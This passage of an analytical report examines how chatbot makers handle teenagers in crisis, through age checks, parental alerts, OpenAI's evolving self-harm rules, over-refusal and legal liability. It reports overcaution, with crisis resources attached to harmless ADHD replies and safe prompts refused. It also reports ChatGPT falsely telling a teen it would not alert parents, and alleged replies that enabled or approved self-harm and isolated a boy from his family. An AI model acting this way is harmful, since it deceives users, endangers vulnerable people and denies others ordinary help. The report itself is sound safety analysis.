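If acting on a false alarm does a hundredth as much harm as acting on a real one does good, the company should act once the probability that the alarm is real reaches about 1%. If it does half as much harm, the company should wait until the probability is above 33%.

| Action | Who finds out | Main cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | Only the user | Annoyance, and the user may start to ignore such messages |
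| Switch to a safer model | Only the user | A slower or more cautious reply |
| Human review | Company staff | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Alert to a trusted contact | Someone the user chose | Embarrassment, and worry for the contact |
| Alert to a parent | A parent | Conflict at home, or danger if the parent is abusive |
| Call to emergency services | Police or an ambulance crew | A frightening visit that may end in injury or an unwanted hospital stay |

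Showing a helpline message does little harm, so a chatbot can show one even on weak evidence that a user is in danger. But the messages become less useful when they appear everywhere, because a teenager who has already seen the number many times may not read it when it matters. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, testers sent ChatGPT 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The institute's experts thought none of the prompts called for a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's replies included one.

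Switching models also has little downside. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reports that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before they reply. OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. The switch doesn't alert anyone else, so it does little for a teenager who needs an adult to step in.

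When OpenAI launched parental controls, it said a small trained team would review possible emergencies before the company alerted a parent. Human review reduces false alarms, but it delays alerts and leaves users with somewhat less privacy. The company also said in September 2025 that it was working on letting users name trusted contacts. A teenager who doesn't want a parent to know might accept an alert to an aunt or an older brother, but would have to name that person in advance, probably before anything was wrong.

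Alerting parents may be the most useful action for many teenagers, because a parent can sit with a child and get them to a doctor. But parents are sometimes part of the danger. In one Youth AI Safety Institute test, the character was a 14-year-old girl who lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that contacting him would put her at risk. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, though it isn't clear that alerting him would have been right. A human reviewer might have noticed the risk and looked for another adult.

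Calling emergency services makes sense only when the danger is immediate and the evidence is strong. A company may not know where the user is, and police in the US have sometimes injured or killed people during welfare checks. The 988 crisis line calls emergency services for fewer than 2% of its contacts, because its counsellors can usually resolve the situation by talking. Axios reported that OpenAI, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police. Two weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would try to reach the parents of an under-18 user who had suicidal thoughts and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

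### Whether teenagers would stop confiding

Alerts could also lead teenagers to hide their distress from chatbots. Most of the young people in the RAND survey who had asked a chatbot for advice had told nobody else, and many probably valued the privacy.

Nobody seems to have measured how parental alerts change what teenagers tell a chatbot, but there is some evidence from medicine. In 1997 Carol Ford, a specialist in adolescent health, and her colleagues played 562 Californian teenagers a recording of a doctor's appointment. Of those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 67% said they would go back, compared with 53% of those who heard no promise. The share was 72% when the promise was unconditional and 62% when it had exceptions.

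If the same holds for chatbots, exceptions to confidentiality for danger will deter some teenagers, but explaining them is still better than not mentioning confidentiality at all. The study measured what teenagers said they would do with a doctor, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots.

Whether it matters that teenagers stop confiding in ChatGPT depends on where they turn instead. A boy who stops telling it about his plans is probably safer if he tells a friend, but not if he tells nobody. A company can at least avoid misleading teenagers. In one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT told the user that it would not contact their parents, although the account had a linked parent and alerts were on. A teenager who later learned that this was false might not trust the next adult who promised to help.

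### Estimating who is under 18

Age prediction estimates from behaviour whether a user is under 18. Suppose 100,000 of a million users are minors, and a predictor identifies 90% of the minors but misclassifies 5% of the adults. It would miss 10,000 minors and put 45,000 adults under teenage restrictions.

The precision is 90,000 / 135,000, or 67%. This predictor is worse than the danger detector on both measures, but a far larger share of its alarms are correct because minors are much more common than users in danger. A company that wants to miss fewer minors can restrict more adults, who can then prove their age. Altman wrote that OpenAI would treat users as under 18 when it was unsure of their age.

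The 10,000 missed minors may be at greater risk than those the software identifies. Some will have given a false age to get the adult version, and the software may overestimate the age of a teenager who chats about adult problems late at night. Nobody has published a comparison of the two groups.

Every way of checking age has a different weakness:

| Method | Error | Privacy | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
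| Stated birthdate | Wrong whenever the user lies | Reveals very little | Very easy |
| Age prediction | Misses some minors and restricts some adults | The company analyses conversations and habits | Harder, though many false ages may go unnoticed |
| Identity document | Few errors if the document is genuine and the user's own | Reveals a name, a face and often an address | Hard alone, easier with an adult's help |
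| Face estimate | Poor near the age of 18 | Needs a picture of the face, even if the company deletes it | Varies a lot between systems |
| Parental account | Few errors if the family sets it up honestly | Links the child's account to the parent's | Easy if the child can decline or leave |

Software that estimates age from a face is too imprecise to separate users just under 18 from those just over it. When the US standards agency NIST tested six programs in 2024, the best had an average error of about three years on visa photographs. That is accurate enough to tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

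Identity documents are more reliable, but many people don't have one, and companies or their contractors have to keep the copies safe. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted in disputes about their age. A teenager might reasonably not want a passport photo stored with a record of conversations about suicide.

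Combining methods is probably the most practical choice. Software first estimates everyone's age, and only people who dispute the estimate show their face or an identity document. OpenAI does roughly this, and laws such as Britain's Online Safety Act push some services towards stronger checks.

### Character.AI's age restriction

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat, its main product, for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, lowered the limit over the following weeks, and ended their access by 25 November. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with its characters. To enforce the restriction, the company combined its own age-prediction model with checks by an outside firm.

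One advantage of closing chat to teenagers is that the company no longer has to detect every sign of danger in their conversations. Character.AI's characters responded badly to simulated users in crisis, so the restriction probably prevented many harmful conversations.

But the safeguard now depends entirely on the age check. Minors it misses get the adult product, with characters built for friendship and romance, and adults it wrongly flags as minors lose that product until they prove their age. Some teenagers depended on the chats, which is presumably why the company closed them gradually. It doesn't seem to have published how many minors its checks catch or where the excluded teenagers went.

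### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but gave them a different version, which it announced on 18 August 2026. This version uses the same underlying models, with instructions, classifiers, settings and reminders for teenage accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

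Its main protections are:

- stricter handling of self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, which teenagers can't switch off
- instructions not to use romantic language, encourage dependence or suggest that ChatGPT has feelings
- reminders to take a break, which according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) follow 90 minutes of activity within three hours
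- optional parental controls, including hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and alerts in some high-risk situations.

Giving chatbots special instructions for teenage users can prevent many failures. SAFE-Teen's teen-aware prompt did so, but it didn't help chatbots notice indirect signs of suicide risk.

The parental controls work only for families who link their accounts. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that parents can't read the chats through these controls, so they depend on OpenAI to tell them when something is wrong. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* reports that a teenager can also end the link, although the parent gets a notice.

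Suppose a tenth of families link their accounts, age prediction finds 90% of teenagers, and the danger detector catches 95% of those at risk. If these are independent, alerts would reach the parents of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 8.6%, of teenagers in danger. Improving the detector to 100% would raise this to only 9%, while doubling the number of linked families would raise it to 17%. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky, who work with Common Sense Media, ask OpenAI how many families have linked accounts. They say that most families don't benefit from parental controls because people don't understand or adopt them.

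OpenAI published its first figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day, and that under 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager paused or left within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026).

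The average is reassuring about ordinary use, but the reported deaths mostly involve heavy or deeply personal use. If 2% of the 12 million American teenagers who have used ChatGPT went over three hours, that would be 240,000 people. The reminder figure also lacks a comparison group, and someone who has been chatting for 90 minutes may be about to stop anyway. OpenAI could test whether the reminder makes a difference by delaying it for a random group of users.

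### What Common Sense Media's tests found

On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep them off it. Its testers sent prompts from teenage accounts in July and early August and repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. The institute is not obviously hostile to OpenAI. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies it evaluates.

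Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused all requests for romantic or sexual role-play and generally did not help with self-harm or disordered eating. Its advice about friends, family and puberty was mostly suitable. But it still talked like a friend, and its replies to prompts about friendship and attachment were almost the same as before the launch.

Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The results on 13-year-olds' accounts were mixed:

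| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a particular kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Contained a question | Nearly all | 13% |

The institute emphasises that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals. For suicide and self-harm alone, 88% of replies gave some resource both before and after the launch, below the institute's standard of 95%. The increase in replies that mention trusted adults may matter more than the decrease in replies that give hotline numbers, because a nearby adult can help a teenager who never calls a hotline.

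The loss of questions about the user's condition is more worrying. Before the teen version launched, ChatGPT often asked whether the user was hurt or felt faint. A counsellor learns how much danger someone is in mainly by asking, so a chatbot that doesn't ask has less information for every later decision. The change may come from the teen version or from a model update, since the institute tested ChatGPT before and after the launch and couldn't separate the two causes.

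To test parental alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent. Testers played teenagers who talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. None of the accounts produced an alert.

Alerts did arrive on accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one account sent 541 prompts that warranted a crisis resource and produced two alerts, which came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account sent 251 such prompts and produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on its subject. Neither of these later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no more when testers continued with the same subjects.

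The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on a long history of worrying messages than on how serious a message is. This is plausible, but four alerts are too few to establish it. The accounts also differed in more than their message history, since the new ones were free and the ones that produced alerts were paid.

### OpenAI's response

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the tests don't accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. The company makes three main points, some stronger than others.

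OpenAI says that linking a parent's account can take several hours, so the alerts may be missing because most of the tests finished before alerts became active. The institute says OpenAI put the delay at about three hours and added it to a help page only after seeing a draft of the report. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but the institute doesn't say how many.

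The objection seriously weakens the result for the new accounts. If only six of them had a working link, getting no alerts in six attempts would be statistically compatible with a system that sends an alert up to 39% of the time. But even 39% would be a poor alert rate for explicit talk of suicide, and the objection doesn't apply to the older account whose alert came three days late. A three-hour delay shouldn't matter much to a family that links its accounts months before a crisis, though it could matter a lot to a parent who links them because they are worried that evening.

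Testers used several accounts with a registered age of 19 and wrote about middle school, puberty and being 13. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, but the accounts never moved to the teen version, even when ChatGPT's own replies gave the user's age as 13. According to Fried, OpenAI responded that it deliberately combines several signals and that the process may take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra protection.

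OpenAI is right that one statement of age is weak evidence, because an adult may be joking or writing a story. The seven-day test ended before the two weeks were up, so it can't show that the predictor fails. But two weeks is a long time for a suicidal teenager to wait. OpenAI could apply the full protections as soon as a user gives an age under 18, then remove them if later evidence suggests the user is an adult. The main drawback is that this would briefly restrict some adults by mistake.

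Third, OpenAI says its own, larger data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the test period. This doesn't contradict the institute's result, because the number of displays can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or more of them mention suicide, even if the share of serious messages that get a hotline falls. OpenAI could settle this by publishing that share.

The company could answer most of the other questions from its own records, including how many alerts it sends, how long they take and how often a reviewer decides a flag was false. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to find the cases the software missed. Reviewers would have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, and with 75 missed users among 988,590, they would read about 13,000 users' conversations for every miss they found.

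Parents will probably trust the alerts more than these results justify. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that parents who believe the announcement will expect the chatbot to alert them if their child is in trouble. A parent who gets no alert may then watch their child less closely than a parent without the feature.

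The institute's proposal to keep teenagers off ChatGPT has a similar weakness to Character.AI's restriction. Teenagers who registered as adults would lose even the protections that worked in the tests, unless age prediction identified them. The institute reports that it couldn't get the predictor to work. Other teenagers would move to different chatbots, some of which respond much worse to users in crisis. The institute suggests, as one option, requiring a linked parent for every teenage account. This would reach more families, but it would shut out teenagers whose parents refuse or who can't safely tell their parents they use ChatGPT.

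## Why rules against listed harms leave gaps

A company that correctly identifies a teenager in danger still has to decide how its chatbot should reply. The obvious approach is to list harmful kinds of reply and forbid them. OpenAI had a written rule about self-harm before it launched ChatGPT and has rewritten it several times since, so its documents are a good test of what such a rule can do.

### How OpenAI's self-harm rule changed

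The earliest version of these rules appears in July 2022 guidelines that OpenAI used for fine-tuning (the training that turns a model into an assistant), according to the catalogue entry *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*. Edelson PC reproduces the relevant page in the Raine complaint. The guidelines called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when a user requested inappropriate content, which included self-harm, defined as "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". Fortune (2023) reported on the guidelines that February, along with OpenAI's admission that fine-tuning sometimes "falls short of our intent".

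In May 2024 OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the *Model Spec*, its published document on how its models should behave. The table shows the rule in the first draft from May 2024 and in the versions from February and October 2025.

| Version | What the chatbot must not do | How it should treat a user in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Provide content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | No separate instruction in the passage on inappropriate content |
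| May 2024 | "Encourage or enable self-harm" | Let the user feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | The same, now under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations" | Similar, with more about empathy, and "never change or quit the conversation" |
| October 2025 | The same, plus a ban on encouraging delusions or mania | Similar, but with equal care for indirect signs of danger, and support for the user's ties to other people |

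In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), these principles put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage offline relationships. They also require extra care in listed areas, including self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

### The plaintiffs' reading

The Raines' lawyers think OpenAI dismantled a safeguard to keep people talking. In *News Alert* (2025), a press summary, they say that the company removed suicide safeguards twice before Adam's death, and that this changes their case from recklessness to intentional misconduct. Jay Edelson told TIME that the instruction to keep the conversation going contradicts the one not to encourage self-harm. OpenAI did not respond to TIME's request for comment (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before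 Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*).

The documents support only part of this account:

- The lawyers say that the 2022 guidelines banned any discussion of suicide. The text they reproduce is about requests for harmful content, and a boy who writes that he wants to die isn't obviously requesting any.
- They say that in May 2024 staying in the conversation became the main instruction and the ban on encouraging self-harm a secondary one. The draft has these the other way round. The ban is a rule that users can't override, while staying is a default.
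- They say that in February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content. Self-harm is indeed missing from that list, but the list was new. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm stayed in the document at the highest level of authority, and the example below it still shows the chatbot refusing to describe methods.

The timing is also less damning than it looks. OpenAI published the first draft five days before it launched GPT-4o, and said in the draft that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts came from earlier training documents. So GPT-4o probably didn't learn from that draft to stay in the conversation. It may have learned this from the older documents, in which case the change came earlier than the lawyers say.

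Self-harm language became more common in Adam's chats after the February revision, but that doesn't show that the revision was the cause. According to the lawyers' summary, the share of his chats that contained such language rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 17% in April. If his crisis was getting worse, the share would have risen the same way under any rule. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT was already giving him information about methods in January. A new document doesn't change a chatbot until the company trains a model on it, and OpenAI wrote in the February version that its models did not yet fully reflect it.

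The two instructions don't really contradict each other, since a crisis counsellor also stays on the line without encouraging suicide. I think the lawyers' better point is that the instructions leave a lot open. "Never quit the conversation" could mean not abandoning someone or answering one more question at 3 a.m. The passages on self-harm and mental health in the first two versions don't cover a conversation that is itself contributing to the harm.

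In a note added to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI presents the February update as a commitment to "customizability, transparency, and intellectual freedom", with guardrails against real harm. That doesn't explain why OpenAI put self-harm under "extra care", which leaves its motive unclear.

### The case against flat refusal

The lawyers want OpenAI to bring back refusal. Many clinicians would object, because a person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may take a refusal as a rejection.

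In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees assess an open model's replies to people who showed risk factors for suicide. They warn that a chatbot that withdraws from such a conversation may discourage the user from seeking further help or make them feel dismissed or abandoned. The clinicians in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) generally supported sending users to human help, because they considered a chatbot too unpredictable in a crisis. But they also thought a user could experience the referral as abandonment. One user in that study avoided the 988 line after it checked their location.

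This is evidence about what experts expect and what some users remember. It doesn't show that refusal leads to more deaths than conversation does, and nobody seems to have tested that.

Other clinicians want a stricter response. In September 2025 a group of them published an open letter, which the complaint cites, recommending that ChatGPT immediately answer any suicidal message by saying that it is not human, that it can't provide the support the person needs, and that they should contact someone they trust or call 988. Unlike "I can't answer that", this reply directs the person to help. But the February 2025 Model Spec includes a very similar reply, which begins "I am not a therapist" and then gives the helpline, as an example of what the chatbot should not write, presumably because OpenAI thought it too cold.

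Over-refusal, which means refusing or deflecting harmless requests, affects many people who are in no danger. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 model fully refused 38% of them. Newer models rarely make such crude mistakes, but they can still misjudge what a user needs. For example, ChatGPT attached crisis resources to routine replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

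Over-refusal also creates pressure to loosen the rules, because a safeguard that annoys most users is unlikely to last. In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. He said this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems, and that the company would now relax most of the restrictions. The Raines' lawyers quote this as proof of bad faith, but it could also be an honest description of a trade-off.

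### Three conversations that a list handles badly

The argument that no list of harms can be enough has three premises:

1. Dangerous conversations are too varied for anyone to list.
2. The same words can be safe or harmful, depending on the user and what came before.
3. Each stricter rule also blocks some help, fiction, study or honest talk.

OpenAI accepts much of this. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's rules to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs something like case law to fill it in. It adds that real use includes many unusual situations that only show up at scale. Because a company facing lawsuits has an obvious interest in this argument, the argument is worth testing against particular conversations.

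According to the complaint, Adam asked ChatGPT what to call his view that life was meaningless and didn't need a meaning. ChatGPT named absurdism and existential nihilism, noted that people can still choose how to live, and asked what mattered to him. A philosophy teacher could have given the same answer. A list of harms is unlikely to include such a conversation, and a ban on such talk would also rule out discussing Albert Camus's *The Myth of Sisyphus*, which begins with the question of suicide.

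Still, Adam had already described feeling no happiness, which changes what a good answer is. The chatbot could explain absurdism and also ask how long he had felt this way. Under a rule that requires this, a philosophy student would get one slightly odd question. So stricter rules block honest talk when they forbid a subject, but much less when they add something to the reply. The difficulty is recognising when to add it, as the allegations in Mathias Habib's case also suggest.

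A student writing about *Romeo and Juliet* needs a chatbot that can discuss the play's two suicides. The 2022 wording covered content that "depicts" suicide, so ChatGPT would refuse to help if it applied the rule literally. The chatbot also can't tell whether the student or the teacher chose the subject.

But a list works rather well for conversations about suicide. The dangerous part is practical detail about methods, which hardly any school essay needs. Newspapers have followed a similar list for years, under which reporters leave out the method and include a source of help. Research on media coverage suggests that this saves lives, without stopping anyone from writing about suicide.

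If a teenager won't talk to anyone else, a chatbot that refuses to talk could cut off the only conversation they are having about the problem. A rule that the chatbot must recommend outside help seems better, but it doesn't cover what the chatbot should do if the teenager declines.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The chatbots recommended outside help in all 2,550 conversations, and in 99.7% of them they did so in the first reply. California has required companion chatbots to do roughly this since January 2026.

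The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after a user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through nearly all ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. Those that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. The researchers tested two versions of five of the chatbots, and the newer version stopped sooner in every case. Nepal and colleagues write that current laws and frameworks don't specify what a chatbot should do when a user refuses outside help.

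If a regulator required chatbots to keep recommending help, Gemini 3.7 Flash would pass despite asking about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject, while the four Claude models, which asked in nearly every reply after a refusal, would fail. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, 2% asked what was stopping them. Courses that teach ordinary people to help someone in a suicidal crisis focus on that question, but a rule that counts referrals would not measure whether the chatbot asks it.

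The scripted user had no stated age and refused in the same words every time, and the researchers used developer interfaces without a system prompt, so a teenager using an app might get better or worse replies. But the experiment shows that a chatbot can follow a sensible rule and still leave most of the problem unsolved.

All three examples suggest that a list isn't enough, but they don't show that lists are useless. A rule against advising a minor to hide suicidal thoughts from every trusted adult would be short, even with an exception for abusive parents, and would block almost no useful replies. It would also cover one of the worst replies alleged in the Raine case.

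### What clinicians disagree about

Some of the gaps remain because experts don't agree on what should fill them. OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed on 71–77% of judgements about whether a reply was desirable, and it called this agreement "fair". The strength of the agreement depends on how often the clinicians would agree by chance. If two clinicians each disliked half of the replies, they would agree on 50% by chance, and 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, would be about halfway from there to perfect agreement. If each disliked only a fifth, they would agree on 68% by chance, and 74% would be less than a fifth of the way. OpenAI didn't give the share of replies its clinicians disliked with its figures.

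*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined why raters disagree. Three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 replies from four models on eight factors. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

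In interviews, one of the three psychiatrists put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. The first might approve of a short reply with a helpline number that the second would consider dismissive. According to Jafari and colleagues, averaging such ratings erases the reasoning behind them. A chatbot trained on the average could learn a style that no psychiatrist would choose.

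Three psychiatrists are a small sample, and they saw isolated replies without the patient's history. Clinicians probably agree more about the worst replies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes 1,350 comparisons between a clinician's rating and a model's, and in 8.4% of them only one of the two ratings indicated a high potential for harm. That figure is low partly because most replies weren't in the worst category, and it compares clinicians with a model rather than with each other. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement is about how good an acceptable reply is. A company can't use that kind of disagreement to excuse a reply that helps a boy prepare for his death.

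### The strongest objections

OpenAI foresaw these harms. The 2022 guidelines and every Model Spec discussed here mention self-harm. The February 2025 version gives "providing self-harm instructions" as an example of how a model could hurt someone by doing what that person asks. OpenAI's *Usage policies* now prohibit exposing minors to graphic self-harm content or promoting unhealthy dieting to them.

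If the complaint quotes the chats accurately, ChatGPT's most serious replies to Adam clearly broke a rule already in force, which prohibited enabling self-harm. A company can foresee a category of harm without foreseeing each conversation in it, but the difficulty of listing every harm doesn't excuse a failure to follow an existing rule.

The objection is weaker for replies that isolated Adam. OpenAI seems to have added its section on real-world ties only in October 2025, six months after he died. One forbidden example is a chatbot that claims to see the user as other people never could, which is very close to what ChatGPT allegedly told Adam about his brother. OpenAI described the change as making "longstanding goals more explicit", and if the goal was longstanding, the company had foreseen this harm too.

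**ChatGPT reliably refused copyrighted text.** The complaint contrasts how ChatGPT treated Adam with its refusal to provide the full text of a book about OpenAI. The February 2025 Model Spec contains a similar refusal involving a children's story about bunnies.

"Reliably" is too strong, since the New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 alleging that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles nearly word for word. Copyright is also an easier problem, because software can compare a reply with a known book but has no such text to check for a conversation that makes a boy lose hope. Detailed information about suicide methods, however, is fairly easy to recognise in a reply, whatever the user's history, and there is rarely a good reason to give it to a 16-year-old. The comparison with copyright is therefore a much stronger argument against OpenAI where ChatGPT gave instructions than where it was merely too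 sympathetic.

**A company can withhold a chatbot without listing its possible harms.** I find this objection the hardest to answer because it accepts all three premises but draws the opposite conclusion. If nobody can list the ways a chatbot might harm a child, perhaps companies shouldn't offer it to children until they know more. Drug regulators take a similar approach to medicines that nobody has tested on children. A company could also withhold only certain features, such as long-term memory, romantic characters or conversations after midnight.

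Any objection to restricting teenagers' use of chatbots has to rest on the drawbacks of the restrictions. Most teenagers use chatbots for homework and other harmless things, age checks miss some minors, and others would move to worse products. These are reasons for caution about a complete ban, but not strong reasons to let chatbots remember teenagers' past conversations or talk with them late at night, because a teenager could lose both features and still get help with chemistry.

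Showing that a company could not have prevented a particular harm takes evidence about what it knew at the time, which safeguard it could have used, and what other users would have lost because of it. People on the companies' side often argue instead from the fact that not every harm can be prevented. That is true of almost every product, but it doesn't settle a particular case, just as a hospital's inability to prevent every infection doesn't excuse a surgeon who didn't wash their hands.

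In Adam Raine's case, the 23 messages that allegedly scored above 90% for self-harm make it very hard to believe that OpenAI could not have acted. In Mathias Habib's case, a reasonable safeguard might well have allowed most of the philosophical discussion. But OpenAI's written rules had for almost two years prohibited the approving answer he allegedly got when he asked whether to end his life.

### Alternatives to a longer list

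A company can train a model's general judgement with broad principles and many examples, and hope that it handles new situations sensibly. *SpecEval* (2025) contrasts OpenAI's detailed specification with Anthropic's "constitution" of principles for its Claude models. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, Anthropic warns that a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about covering itself than about the user.

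Some evidence suggests that training achieves more than rewording a rule. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm has barely changed since May 2024, but OpenAI's score on difficult conversations about suicide improved between August and October 2025, and its score for emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI had trained the model with detailed guides to good and bad replies, which clinicians helped check, although OpenAI also wrote the tests. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that its notes on earlier signs of danger did not meaningfully change which replies users preferred in ordinary chats, so attention to context may not make those chats much worse.

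Judgement is harder to inspect than a rule. OpenAI argues that if a model were told only to be "helpful and safe", it would decide where the limits should be, and people would have no way to debate them. In the results on declined referrals, the Claude models tended to ask about safety but drop the referral. Without a stated standard, it's hard to say whether that was good judgement about a person who had just said no or a serious mistake.

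Multiple safeguards protect better when they fail independently. Suppose a detector misses 20% of dangerous conversations and the model responds badly in 5%. If these failures are independent, both occur in only 1% of dangerous conversations. But if the same conversations tend to cause both failures, both could occur in as many as 5%. A second safeguard that looks for the same explicit words as the first therefore adds little protection.

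The audit of the mental health chatbot Ash is encouraging on this point because the chatbot itself gave crisis resources in nearly all the risky conversations that its detection program was known to have missed. OpenAI also uses layers, and wrote in August 2025 that its classifiers automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors. It is unclear how much of this was in place when Adam was using ChatGPT. If, as alleged, the flags in his case led to no further action, the detector did not provide a second safeguard.

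**Narrower products for minors** The narrowest chatbots only use replies that people wrote in advance, so they can't generate a dangerous one. They also have the best trial results for reducing distress, although they are much less flexible. Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, began as this kind of program, and its harmful diet advice came to light after the company running it had added generative AI.

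A company can also restrict what a general-purpose chatbot does with teenagers. In SAFE-Teen, adding a prompt for teenage users greatly reduced failures on romantic boundaries and emotional dependence, but it did not greatly reduce how often the chatbot missed hints of suicide risk. Such restrictions seem to work well when the company can remove a behavior, but badly when the chatbot has to notice signs of risk.

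Even a chatbot that only teaches algebra will eventually get a message from a student who wants to die, and it can't treat that message as off topic. Its maker still needs a rule for responding, a model that can recognise such a message when it is worded indirectly, and preferably a way to alert a school counsellor.

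## What courts, regulators and monitoring can do after release

A company can follow a written rule while its chatbot fails in a way the rule-makers didn't foresee. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, doesn't require anyone to list the possible failures in advance. A company that expects to pay whenever its chatbot contributes to a death has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent another, whether that is a better model, a limit on night-time use or a phone call from a trained reviewer.

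### How liability is meant to prevent harm

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand put this reasoning into a formula. If a precaution costs B, and leaving it out creates a probability P of a loss L, then leaving it out is negligent when:

B < P × L

Suppose a safeguard would cost $20 million a year and prevent five deaths, and courts award $10 million per death when a family wins. If every family sues and wins, the company expects to pay $50 million without the safeguard, so adding it saves money. The safeguard stops saving money if the company expects to pay less than 40% of that $50 million. If only one family in ten wins, the company expects to pay $5 million and saves $15 million by leaving the safeguard out.

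The share of harmed families who win in court could easily be below one in ten, since many never see the chats. Punitive damages, which a court adds to punish a defendant, can partly make up for the missing cases. If one family in ten wins, its total award would have to be ten times its actual loss for the company to pay for all the harm, and that is about the most the US Supreme Court normally allows.

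Strict liability goes further than negligence because the maker of a defective product pays even if it was careful. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that this changes how much of a risky activity a company does. A careful company that is liable only for negligence has no financial reason to ask whether 14-year-olds need long-term memory in a chatbot at all, but strict liability might give it one.

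### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most of the families suing OpenAI rely on product liability, with negligence as an alternative. A product liability claim has four parts.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families can't rely on strict liability and have to prove carelessness. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that calling a chatbot a product brings in a well-developed body of law that some consider "highly punitive".

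American courts have mostly refused to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who became seriously ill after trusting a guide to wild mushrooms, because product liability doesn't cover the ideas in a book. The same court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, since pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot has something in common with both the book and the charts. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, courts have started to avoid the general question of what counts as a product and ask whether a particular feature works like a product component or a safety mechanism.

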